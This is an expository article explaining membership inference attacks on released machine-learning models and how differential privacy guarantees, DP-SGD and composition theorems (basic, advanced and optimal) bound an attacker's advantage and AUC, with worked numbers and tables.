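# Composition of differentially private mechanisms and the membership inference risk of a released model

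## What membership inference and differential privacy are

Membership inference tries to determine, from a trained machine-learning model or another published result, whether a particular record was in the data used to produce it. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the output of a randomised computation, and therefore on how much the output can reveal about that record. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistics drawn from databases, and engineers now also use it to train neural networks. A training program uses the same data thousands of times, and each use can leak a little information, so the leaks add up. Composition refers both to combining such computations and to the rule that gives their joint privacy guarantee.

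Learning that someone is in a dataset can be harmful, depending on who else is in it. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well a cancer immunotherapy will work. The people in its training data had cancer, so an attacker who has someone's blood results and finds out that they were in that data learns their diagnosis, even though the model never outputs one. For a model of the general population, the same discovery may be of no use to an attacker.

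### The membership game

Researchers state the attack as a game between a challenger, who holds the data and trains the model, and an attacker. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) plays it for one fixed record at a time:

1. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads the target record goes into the dataset, on tails it stays out.
2. The challenger trains a model on the result.
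3. The attacker receives the model and the target record, and guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who ignores the model is right half the time. Anything better than that, over many repetitions, has to come from the model.

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) use a different game, in which the challenger trains the model first and a coin flip then decides whether the attacker gets a random record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population. This version takes less computation because one trained model can be used to test every record, and most published attack results come from it. But it measures the risk to an average record, and the risk to an outlier can be much higher, as Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK*, a survey of privacy games. To measure one person's risk, the game must fix the record in advance.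 To measure the worst case, which is what differential privacy limits, the game must let the attacker choose the record.

The rules must also specify what the attacker can see. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while one with white-box access also has the model's parameters, as happens when a company puts a model on its customers' phones.

The attacker usually computes a score for the record and answers "member" if the score passes a threshold. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) follows this template. Yeom and colleagues proposed a very simple score, the model's error on the record, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) takes as its starting point. Models tend to have slightly lower error on examples they have trained on, so a low error suggests a member.

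### Counting the attacker's successes

Take ten records, five of them members, and let the score be the model's confidence in the correct answer. The numbers here are invented.

| Score | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

Suppose the attacker flags every record that scores above 0.80. This correctly flags four of the five members, a true positive rate of 0.8, and wrongly flags one of the five non-members, a false positive rate of 0.2. The attacker's advantage is the difference between the two rates, 0.6, and no other threshold gives a larger one on these ten records. Yeom and colleagues show that when members and non-members are equally likely, advantage equals twice the share of correct guesses, minus one. Here the attacker is right about eight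 of the ten records, so this formula also gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

If the threshold rises to 0.93, the attacker flags only two records, both members. The true positive rate drops to 0.4 and the advantage also drops, but there are no false positives. An attacker who wants to be sure about a few people and does not care about the rest would prefer this threshold. Auditors therefore often measure the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate of 1% or 0.1%, as *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes. An attack can do well on that measure even when its accuracy is close to random guessing.

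The area under the curve (AUC) measures an attack's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered. AUC is also the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The toy data contain 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The top two members score higher than all five non-members, the next two score higher than four each, and the member at 0.60 scores higher than two. The member therefore has the higher score in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

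In the game about one fixed record, the AUC is the probability that a model trained with the record gives it a higher score than a model trained without it. Knolle and colleagues use this AUC to measure each patient's risk. The AUC for one record can be high even when the AUC over the whole dataset is low.

### Neighbouring datasets, epsilon and delta

The coin flip in the game selects one of two datasets that differ in one record. Differential privacy also compares such datasets, which are called neighbours. A mechanism is any randomised computation on the data whose output is released, and it is differentially private if its outputs on neighbouring datasets are hard to tell apart.

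Two datasets can "differ in one record" in more than one sense. Under the most common convention, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under another, the datasets are the same size, but one record has a different value in each. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, gives the example of a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a 1 changes it by 2. At the same epsilon, a guarantee for replacement is therefore roughly twice as strong, so two epsilons are directly comparable only if they follow the same convention.

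The definition has two numbers in it, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ). A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

This inequality means that the presence of a single record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus an additive δ. The set S could be all the models that would lead a certain attacker to answer "member". The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the inequality must hold for every S, and it covers an attacker who already knows all the other records, because it must hold for every pair of neighbours. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), the original paper on private deep learning, even allows for an attacker who controls the rest of the training data.

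Epsilon is an exponent, so the factor e^ε grows quickly as epsilon increases. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, and at ε = 1 it is 2.72. If δ is zero, ε = 1 means that an outcome that occurs in 10% of runs without the record can occur in at most 27% of runs with it. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an epsilon of up to 10 as the widely used goal in deep learning, though they admit that the guarantee at that level "might seem dubious".

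Delta is the allowance for exceeding the limit. In the worst mechanism it permits, each record has an output that can occur only if that record is present, and that output occurs with probability delta. In a dataset of a million records, a delta of one in 100,000 would then expose ten people on average. The usual advice is therefore to keep delta far below one divided by the number of records. The Gaussian noise used in private training does not fail in this all-or-nothing way. The same noise satisfies a range of epsilon and delta pairs, with a larger epsilon for every smaller delta, so stating the guarantee requires both values.

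The differential privacy guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any particular model file, because it concerns what the procedure would have produced from slightly different data. The inequality also holds with the same ε and δ after an attacker runs any computation on the output, as long as they don't go back to the data.

### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the program takes a batch of records and computes a gradient for each one: the direction in which a change to the model's parameters would increase the error on that record fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction of the average. One could imagine leaving all this alone and adding noise to the finished model. Abadi and colleagues explain why that works badly. Nobody has a useful, tight estimate of how far one record can move the final parameters,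 and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Their method, DP-SGD, puts the noise inside each step:

1. Sample a batch. Each record enters it independently with probability q, the sampling rate.
2. Compute each record's gradient and clip it. If it is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C; otherwise leave it as it is.
3. Sum the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
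5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.

With 60,000 records and a sampling rate of 0.01, a batch contains about 600 records. Suppose the clipping limit and the noise multiplier are both 4. A gradient of length 10 is scaled down to length 4, and one of length 3 is unchanged. No record can move the sum by more than 4, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 4 × 4 = 16.

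Private training must clip each record's gradient before summing, because a single record with an enormous gradient could otherwise dominate the average before the limit took effect. Ordinary training often clips too, for stability, but there clipping the average is usually enough. The limit C does not affect the privacy calculation, since the noise grows in proportion to it. For a given delta, epsilon depends on the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps.

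### A mechanism can be one step or a whole run

By the definition above, a single step of DP-SGD is a mechanism, which *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) calls the "subsampled Gaussian mechanism". The full training run, from the random starting parameters to the last update, is also a mechanism. Each has its own epsilon, and the two can differ greatly. For a sampling rate of 0.01, a noise multiplier of 4 and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues calculate an epsilon of about 1.26 for the run, at a delta of one in 100,000. The epsilon of a single step is on the order of 0.01.

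The level above the run is the release, which is everything computed from the data that outsiders can see. It may include several models, or a model and some tables of statistics. The simplest rule for a release is to add the epsilons. According to training slides from NIST, the US standards agency, two releases with epsilons ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined epsilon of ε₁ + ε₂.

The protection for a set of published averages depends on whether epsilon is set for each average or for the whole release. In OpenDP's *Membership Attack*, a worked example from an open-source privacy project, the attacker sees only the average of each yes-or-no attribute over a hidden group, and checks whether a person resembles those averages more than outsiders do. One average reveals almost nothing. With 4,000 exact averages over 30 people, the attack found more than 80% of the members with practically no false alarms.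 The example then adds noise, with a total epsilon of 1 split evenly over all the averages. Against groups of five, a simpler version of the attack, which had worked on exact answers, now flagged both members and non-members about half the time. With 4,000 averages, each one had an epsilon of 0.00025. If the publisher had instead allowed an epsilon of 1 for every average, each answer would have looked well protected, but the epsilons would have added up to 4,000.

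*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) describes a similar case in a commercial product, using the operating system's code to reconstruct how Apple budgeted the data it collected from users. Each item sent to Apple's servers had an epsilon of 1 or 2. The system allowed a total of up to 16 a day across four applications and renewed this allowance daily for as long as the user stayed opted in. The same system can therefore be correctly described by an epsilon of 1 for a single item or by a permitted total of 480 over 30 days.

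An epsilon means little unless the reader knows which mechanism it describes. Ponomareva and colleagues ask anyone who reports a guarantee to state what the mechanism outputs and which uses of the data the guarantee covers, for example whether it includes the trial runs used to choose the training settings. A reader who finds only "ε = 1" in a model's documentation cannot tell whether it describes a step, a run or the whole release. An attacker can use everything that is public, so the question is whether a small epsilon for one mechanism limits what the attacker can learn from everything released.

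## What epsilon for a single mechanism says about an attacker

Suppose an attacker sees the output of one mechanism, such as a noisy average or a trained model, and nothing else that depends on the data. As in the membership game, the attacker must decide which of two neighbouring datasets produced the output. This is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the record is absent. A false positive means rejecting that hypothesis when it is true, and a missed member means failing to reject it when it is false. Epsilon and delta limit how rare both errors can be at once, and that limit is enough to calculate the highest possible advantage and AUC.

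### The region of possible attacks

An attack that answers "member" or "non-member" splits the mechanism's possible outputs into two sets. Let S be the set on which it answers "member". If the record is in the data, the probability that the output falls in S is the true positive rate (TPR). If the record is not in the data, that probability is the false positive rate (FPR). The inequality that defines differential privacy holds for every set of outputs, so it holds for this one:

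TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

It also holds with the two datasets swapped, and for the outputs on which the attack answers "non-member". This gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR).

*Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states that the true positive rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two right-hand sides. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who wrongly flags only 1% of non-members can find at most 2.7% of the members. To catch 99% of the members, an attacker has to flag at least 97% of the non-members.

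*A statistical framework for differential privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008) proved the cautious attacker's limit for δ = 0. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) extended the result to any δ and proved the converse: if every test on every pair of neighbours obeys both constraints, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private. An (ε, δ) guarantee is therefore equivalent to these limits on what attackers can achieve.

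On a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate, random guessing gives the diagonal. When δ = 0, the two constraints set an upper bound on every possible attack. The bound rises from the bottom left corner with slope e^ε, bends once, and continues to the top right corner with slope e^(−ε). A larger epsilon moves the bound towards the top left corner, where a perfect attack would be.

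The graph can also rule out an epsilon, because an attack above the roof for that epsilon disproves it. In the earlier example with ten records, one threshold gave a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. If an attacker could sustain those rates over many repetitions, the mechanism's epsilon would have to be at least ln 4 (about 1.39) when δ = 0. Ten records are far too few to establish such rates. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, give an example with 200 trials, in which the attacker misses 35 of 100 members and wrongly flags 25 of 100 non-members. Those rates suggest an epsilon of at least 0.96, but the 90% interval around that figure is 0.52 to 1.27.

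### The corner, and the limits on advantage and AUC

For δ = 0, the two lines of the roof meet where

FPR = 1/(1 + e^ε) and TPR = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

At this corner the attacker makes both kinds of mistake equally often. A survey described in *On Privacy of Socially Contagious Attributes* (Rezaei and Gao, 2019) puts an attacker exactly there. Each person flips a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question, then answers at random on heads and truthfully on tails. The answer is true three times out of four, so a "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. That makes e^ε = 3 and ε about 1.10. An attacker who believes every answer has a true positive rate of 3/4 and a false positive rate of 1/4, which matches the formulas. The same coin flips could randomize the answer to "is this record in the dataset?"

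The limit on advantage follows from adding the two constraints together. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) puts them in a convenient form: if one of the two error rates is multiplied by e^ε, their sum is still at least 1 − δ. This is true whichever error rate gets the multiplier. Adding the two versions gives

(1 + e^ε) · (false positive rate + missed-member rate) ≥ 2(1 − δ).

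Advantage is one minus the sum of the two error rates, so

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

When δ = 0, an attacker's true positive rate can exceed their false positive rate by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is the height of the ROC bound's corner above the diagonal. In the coin-flip survey, where ε = ln 3, this maximum is 1/2.

For AUC, think of an attacker who gives each output a score. Every threshold on the score is a test, so every point of the attacker's curve lies under the roof, and the area under the curve cannot exceed the area under the roof. For δ = 0 that area is

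AUC ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

This equals the true positive rate at the corner, and also the highest accuracy possible when members and non-members are equally common. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) proves that, for every epsilon, there is a mechanism against which the best attacker reaches this accuracy. Rezaei and Gao give an AUC limit that includes delta, 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε), and, like the survey, prove it for mechanisms with two possible outputs. For mechanisms with more outputs, the area under the roof is 1 − (1 − δ)²/(1 + e^ε). At a delta of one in 100,000, the two formulas give the same value after rounding.

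The table gives the limits for δ = 0.

| Epsilon | Highest advantage | Highest AUC | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.525 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.622 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.731 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.881 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 0.9993 | 0.9997 | 99.97% |

For small epsilons there is a shortcut: the advantage limit is about ε/2, and the AUC limit about 0.5 + ε/4.

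These limits apply to each record separately, including the most exposed outlier. They also apply to rates averaged over many records, because the average of points below a straight line is also below it. An AUC measured over a whole dataset therefore has the same upper limit, on average over training runs. The limit can be lower for a specific kind of noise, because the mechanism's full trade-off curve may lie well inside the region that a single pair of epsilon and delta allows. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) uses this curve to find the highest true positive rate at each false positive rate.

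### Earlier limits on advantage

Yeom and colleagues proved that, for δ = 0, an attacker's advantage is at most e^ε − 1. This bound is loose. At ε = 0.1 it allows an advantage of 0.105, about twice the true maximum, and at ε = 0.5 it allows 0.649 instead of 0.245. It reaches 1 at ε = ln 2, or about 0.69, and excludes nothing from there on because advantage can never exceed 1. A guarantee with ε = 1 keeps the advantage below one half, but a reader who relied on this bound would conclude that it gives no protection against membership inference.

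Yeom and colleagues' limit is loose because it uses only one of the two constraints. If TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR, then the advantage is at most (e^ε − 1) · FPR, and their limit sets the false positive rate to 1. But an attacker who flags every non-member has no advantage. In *That which we call private* (2019), Erlingsson and colleagues set the true positive rate to 1 instead, which gives a tighter limit of 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ). This limit never exceeds 1, and at ε = 1 it is 0.632. Reaching it would still require flagging every member while leaving many non-members unflagged, which the other constraint forbids.

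Humphries, Oya and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Does Not Bound Membership Inference*, used both constraints to derive a limit of (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) on the attacker's advantage. On the graph, points with the same advantage lie on a line parallel to the diagonal. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that the line for this limit touches the corner of the region, while the lines for the older limits do not touch the region. No formula that uses only epsilon and delta can give a tighter limit.

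### Where the limits stop being useful

The AUC limit is below 1 for any finite epsilon, but it approaches 1 quickly as epsilon grows. At ε = 4, which Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues described in 2022 as a common choice in practice, the limit is 0.982. At ε = 10, an attacker could be wrong about as few as one record in 22,000. Humphries and colleagues conclude that values of 10 or more offer no worst-case protection in terms of advantage.

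The epsilon at which the guarantee stops being useful depends on how the attack's success is measured. An attacker who tolerates false positives on only 0.1% of non-members finds at most 5.5% of the members at ε = 4, even though the AUC limit at that epsilon is almost 1. The limit on the share of members found gets close to 100% only at about ε = 6.9, where e^ε is about 1,000. For an attacker who needs a false positive rate (FPR) of one in 100,000, even ε = 8 allows a true positive rate (TPR) of only 3%. Delta also begins to matter at rates this low, and an attacker who makes no false positives can identify at most a share δ of the members. The measures differ because epsilon directly limits the ratio of TPR to FPR, which *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) calls the multiplicative advantage. With δ = 0, this ratio cannot exceed e^ε. The ordinary advantage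 is the difference between the two rates, which is small when both rates are small, even if their ratio is large.

Attacks can fail even when epsilon is too large to usefully limit their success. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows a pool of records and knows that a random half of them became the training data, but not which half. It constructs an algorithm that satisfies no finite epsilon, yet this attacker is right about any given record at most two-thirds of the time. An attacker who knew all the other records could do much better. A large epsilon therefore doesn't settle whether an attack would succeed, so practitioners often run attack experiments. As *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) warns, these experiments give only a lower bound on leakage,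 and a better attack can overturn a reassuring result.

### What the attacker believed beforehand

Accuracy, as used so far, assumes that half the candidates are members. Real attackers start from other beliefs. If an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is in a hospital's training data, the odds are 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies these odds by the ratio of the output's probability with the person's record to its probability without it. With δ = 0, that ratio is between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so the attacker's odds can rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever they were at the start. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the upper limit in an equivalent form, adding epsilon to the logarithm of the odds.

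The table shows how far an attacker's belief can rise.

| Belief beforehand | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 36% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 5.2% | 75% |

When members are rare, an attack can have a high advantage and still make very unreliable accusations. At ε = 2, the best possible attack has a true positive rate of 0.88, a false positive rate of 0.12 and an advantage of 0.76. If 1% of the candidates are members, about 93% of the people it flags are not members. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) concludes that advantage alone is not a reliable measure of leakage, and also considers the share of accusations that are correct. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) derives limits on that share from epsilon and the starting probability of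 membership.

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker's probability can rise by the most percentage points when it starts at 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). For ε = 4, this starting point is 12%, and the output could raise it to 88%, a gain of 76 percentage points. An attacker who started at 50% could gain only 48. A company that tests its risk only at even odds will therefore underestimate the largest possible rise.

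In *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ϵ in differentially private deep learning*, Bernau, Keller and colleagues (2021) suggest choosing epsilon by first setting ρ, the highest acceptable belief for an attacker who starts at 50%, and then computing ε = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). A ρ of 90% gives an epsilon of about 2.2, and 99% gives about 4.6.

A nonzero δ complicates these statements, because a rare output may shift the odds by more than a factor of e^ε. Kazan and colleagues point out that the definition does not guarantee that the limit on belief holds with probability 1 − δ. In their example, a manager sees noisy counts of how employees answered a question about the manager, and is initially 50% sure that a certain employee answered no. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the manager's belief is certain to stay between 48% and 52%. If δ is instead one in ten million, they can guarantee this range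 with probability at least 99%, which is well below 1 − δ.

### What the limits assume

The attacker in these derivations knows the target's record and every other record, but not whether the target's record was included. Few real attackers know this much. Humphries and colleagues assume it because a limit on this attacker also applies to any attacker who knows less, since the better-informed attacker could ignore the extra information and run the same attack. *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument. Both papers assume that the records are independent of each other. If one person's presence makes a relative's presence more likely, the coin flip effectively changes more than one record, and the limit for neighbouring datasets no longer applies to the attack.

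Independence also separates facts about the population from facts about a participant. Kazan and colleagues recall the standard example of a study finding that smoking causes lung cancer. An insurer that reads the study will revise its estimate of every smoker's risk, including those who never took part. Differential privacy limits what the output reveals as a result of using a particular person's record. It does not prevent the insurer's inference and is not meant to.

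The epsilon must also match the game. In the game where the target record is either added or left out, the formulas can use an epsilon for adding or removing a record directly. Yeom and colleagues' game keeps the dataset the same size, so another record replaces the target when it is absent, and the formulas need an epsilon for replacing a record. If a developer reports ε = 1 for adding or removing a record, the safe value for this game is 2, which raises the AUC limit from 0.731 to 0.881.

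The guarantee covers only the output of this mechanism. If an attacker also has the output of a second mechanism that used the same data, the attacker's test sorts pairs of outputs into "member" and "non-member", and the first mechanism's epsilon does not limit the probabilities of those pairs. A small epsilon for one mechanism therefore does not, by itself, limit an attacker who sees the whole release.

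The gap is very large in private training. One step of the DP-SGD run that Abadi and colleagues analysed has an epsilon of around 0.01, so an attacker who saw only that step's noisy update could reach an AUC of at most about 0.5025. But the run has 10,000 steps, and as Bernau and colleagues note, the target record is either in the data for all of them or for none, so every step provides evidence about whether it was included. Adding up the epsilons gives about 100, which puts the AUC limit at effectively 1. Abadi and colleagues calculate an epsilon of 1.26 for the whole run, which keeps the AUC below about 0.78.

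## How privacy loss adds up over many steps

An employer that pays for its staff's health insurance may see a regularly updated count of employees receiving prenatal care. One count reveals nothing about any particular person. But if the count goes up by one on the day a new employee starts, the two counts together reveal that she is pregnant. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, uses this example to show why a mechanism's privacy cannot be judged in isolation.

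Independent noise on each count hides the change between two counts. But if the employer gets a new noisy count every day for years, it can compare the average count before the hiring date with the average after it, and the noise in both averages shrinks as counts accumulate. Limiting what each mechanism reveals therefore limits what an attacker can learn in total only if the number of mechanisms is also limited. Given both limits, a composition rule gives the joint guarantee.

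### The privacy loss of an output

Suppose that dataset D contains the target record, D′ does not, and the mechanism M produces the output y. The privacy loss of y is

L(y) = ln( Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y] ).

For continuous outputs, the loss is calculated from probability densities instead of probabilities. A positive loss is evidence that the record is present, a negative loss is evidence that it is absent, and the size of the loss is the strength of the evidence. In the survey with coin flips, a "yes" has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, and a "no" has a loss of −1.10. Each output adds its loss to the logarithm of the attacker's odds that the record is present.

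The loss L is random because the output is random, and its distribution determines ε and δ. When δ = 0, a guarantee of ε means the loss always lies between −ε and ε. When δ > 0, it is enough that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Steinke also derives the exact condition, which is slightly easier to meet: the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)) over the outputs of M(D) must be at most δ. An output whose loss is barely above ε adds almost nothing to this average, while an output that could only come from D adds its full probability.

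No attack can use a better score than the privacy loss. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, guessing "member" whenever the loss exceeds a threshold gives a true positive rate at least as high as that of any other test with the same false positive rate.

Now let two mechanisms run on the same data with independent noise. The probability of seeing both outputs is the product of their separate probabilities, for D and for D′ alike. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply, and their logarithms add:

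L(y₁, y₂) = L₁(y₁) + L₂(y₂).

If a survey respondent answers the same question twice, flipping new coins each time, two "yes" answers have a total privacy loss of 2.20, while a "yes" and a "no" have a total of zero. The best AUC an attacker can reach rises from 0.75 with one answer to 0.844 with two.

### Steps that depend on earlier outputs

Training steps are not separate in this way. DP-SGD computes each gradient at the current parameters, which are the result of the earlier noisy updates. The losses still add, because the probability of a sequence of outputs splits into one factor per step:

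Pr[y₁, y₂ | D] = Pr[y₁ | D] · Pr[y₂ | D, y₁].

The same holds for D′, so the logarithm of the ratio is again a sum of two losses, the second calculated given y₁. The two losses are no longer independent, because the first output can affect how much the second one leaks. The composition rules require the second mechanism to stay within its own limit for every possible y₁. DP-SGD meets this requirement by clipping each record's gradient, so that no record can add more than C to the sum of gradients, whatever the current parameters are.

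Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan modelled composition as a game in 2010, which Kairouz and colleagues also use. A hidden bit is fixed at the start. In each round, the attacker picks two neighbouring datasets and a mechanism that satisfies the agreed epsilon and delta, and receives the mechanism's output on the dataset that the hidden bit selects. The attacker can use everything seen so far to plan the next round, and guesses the bit at the end. Composition rules that hold in this game also cover an attacker who only watches a training run.

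The noise must be drawn anew each time. Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy count of all its patients with some disease, then another that leaves out one ward, using the same random draw for both. Each count is private by itself, but subtracting one from the other gives the ward's exact count. Zhang, Venkatesaramani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-Nash Generative Privacy Protection Against Membership Inference Attacks*, describe the best possible rule for correlated mechanisms as an open problem.

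### Basic composition

The simplest rule adds up the worst cases. If mechanism number i satisfies (εᵢ, δᵢ), the whole sequence satisfies

ε_total = ε₁ + … + ε_k and δ_total = δ₁ + … + δ_k.

For k equal steps, this gives (kε, kδ). A thousand steps with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a total epsilon of 100.

When δ must stay at zero, no better rule is possible. Steinke shows this with k numbers published with Laplace noise (a symmetric noise whose probability falls off exponentially on both sides), where one record can change each number by 1. If the record raises all k numbers and every noise draw is positive, each output has its largest possible loss, and the total is exactly kε. But the probability that all k draws are positive is only 2^(−k), so over a thousand steps, the loss would practically never reach the epsilon of 100 in this way.

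Typical losses are much smaller. The loss from a step with δ = 0 cannot always be ε, because every output would then be e^ε times as likely under D as under D′, and the probabilities under each must sum to one. The average loss is at most ε²/2. At ε = 0.1 that is 0.005, one-twentieth of the maximum. Over a thousand steps the average total is at most 5, with a standard deviation of at most about 3.2, so a total near 100 is practically impossible.

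### Advanced composition

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove what is now known as the advanced composition theorem. It allows a small extra delta, δ′, to cover the rare sequences in which the losses nearly all point the same way. For k steps that each satisfy (ε, δ), the total is

ε_total = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1) and δ_total = kδ + δ′.

With ε = 0.1, k = 1,000 and δ′ = 0.00001, the first term is 15.2 and the second is 10.5, totaling about 26. The first term accounts for random variation around the average loss, and the second for the average itself. Steinke proves a version for δ = 0 with a smaller second term, kε²/2, which reduces the total to about 20.

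The total ε depends only weakly on δ′, which enters through the square root of a logarithm. Lowering δ′ from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion raises the total from 26 to 32. The term kδ, however, grows in proportion to the number of steps. If each step has a δ of 0.00001, a thousand steps add up to 0.01, which is far too large for a dataset of any size. Each step in a long run therefore needs a much smaller δ than the run as a whole.

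Advanced composition gives a larger total than simple addition for short sequences. Ten steps with ε = 0.1 each add up to 1, but the advanced formula gives 1.6. With these settings, the advanced formula gives the smaller total only from 29 steps onward. An analyst can always use whichever total is smaller.

### The exact worst case for equal steps

The advanced theorem gives a valid upper bound on total privacy loss, but for some years nobody knew how much it overstated the worst-case loss. Kairouz and colleagues settled this by finding the least private mechanism that a given epsilon and delta allow.

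When δ = 0, the worst mechanism uses only whether the target record is in the data. It reports this correctly with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), using new randomness each time. At ε = 0.1, it is correct 52.5% of the time. After a thousand reports, the attacker expects about 525 reports of "member" if the record is present and 475 if it is absent, with a standard deviation of about 16. When δ is nonzero, the worst mechanism also has probability δ of revealing the answer with certainty.

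No other (ε, δ)-private mechanism can be worse. For any pair of neighbouring datasets, a random procedure can turn one of these reports into an output with exactly the distribution that the other mechanism would have produced, without using the data. An attacker who has the reports could therefore run this procedure and then carry out any attack that would have worked on the other mechanism's outputs.

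The joint guarantee follows from counting votes. For every whole number i from 0 up to k/2, the k steps together satisfy

ε_total = (k − 2i) · ε and δ_total = 1 − (1 − δ)^k · (1 − δᵢ),

where

δᵢ = Σ C(k, ℓ) · (e^((k−ℓ)ε) − e^((k−2i+ℓ)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^k.

The sum runs over ℓ from 0 to i − 1, and C(k, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ steps out of k. Here δᵢ is a number that depends on i, not the delta of a particular step. Setting i = 0 makes the sum empty and gives an epsilon of kε, as in basic composition. Larger values of i give a smaller epsilon and a larger delta. All these pairs hold at once, so every pair constrains an attacker.

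The table compares the rules for steps with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. The advanced and optimal totals allow δ = 0.00001.

| Steps | Basic | Advanced | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 | 17.8 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 153 | 92 |

Kairouz and colleagues show that an ordinary mechanism leaks just as much as a contrived one that simply reports whether a record is present. If a publisher protects a series of counts with two-sided geometric noise, a whole-number version of Laplace noise, and one person's record changes every count, the attacker learns exactly as much as the optimal rule allows. Without knowing more about the mechanisms, an analyst cannot safely claim a stronger privacy guarantee.

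### Unequal steps

In practice, the steps often have different epsilons. A statistical agency might spend more of its privacy budget on a headline figure than on a detailed breakdown. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, extended the optimal rule to this case. For a chosen total delta δ_g, the total epsilon is the smallest ε_g for which

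Suppose k mechanisms run on the same dataset, and the i-th is (εᵢ, δᵢ)-differentially private. Their composition is guaranteed to be (ε_g, δ_g)-differentially private exactly when Σ max( e^(sum of εᵢ in S) − e^(ε_g) · e^(sum of εᵢ outside S), 0 ) / Π(1 + e^(εᵢ)) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ_g)/Π(1 − δᵢ), where the outer sum runs over every subset S of the mechanisms and the products run over all k of them. For a given δ_g, the smallest ε_g ≥ 0 that satisfies this inequality is the tightest bound on total privacy loss that follows from the individual parameters alone.

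The sum on the left runs over every subset S of the steps, and each product runs over all the steps. For the worst mechanism, S is the set of steps whose output indicated "member".

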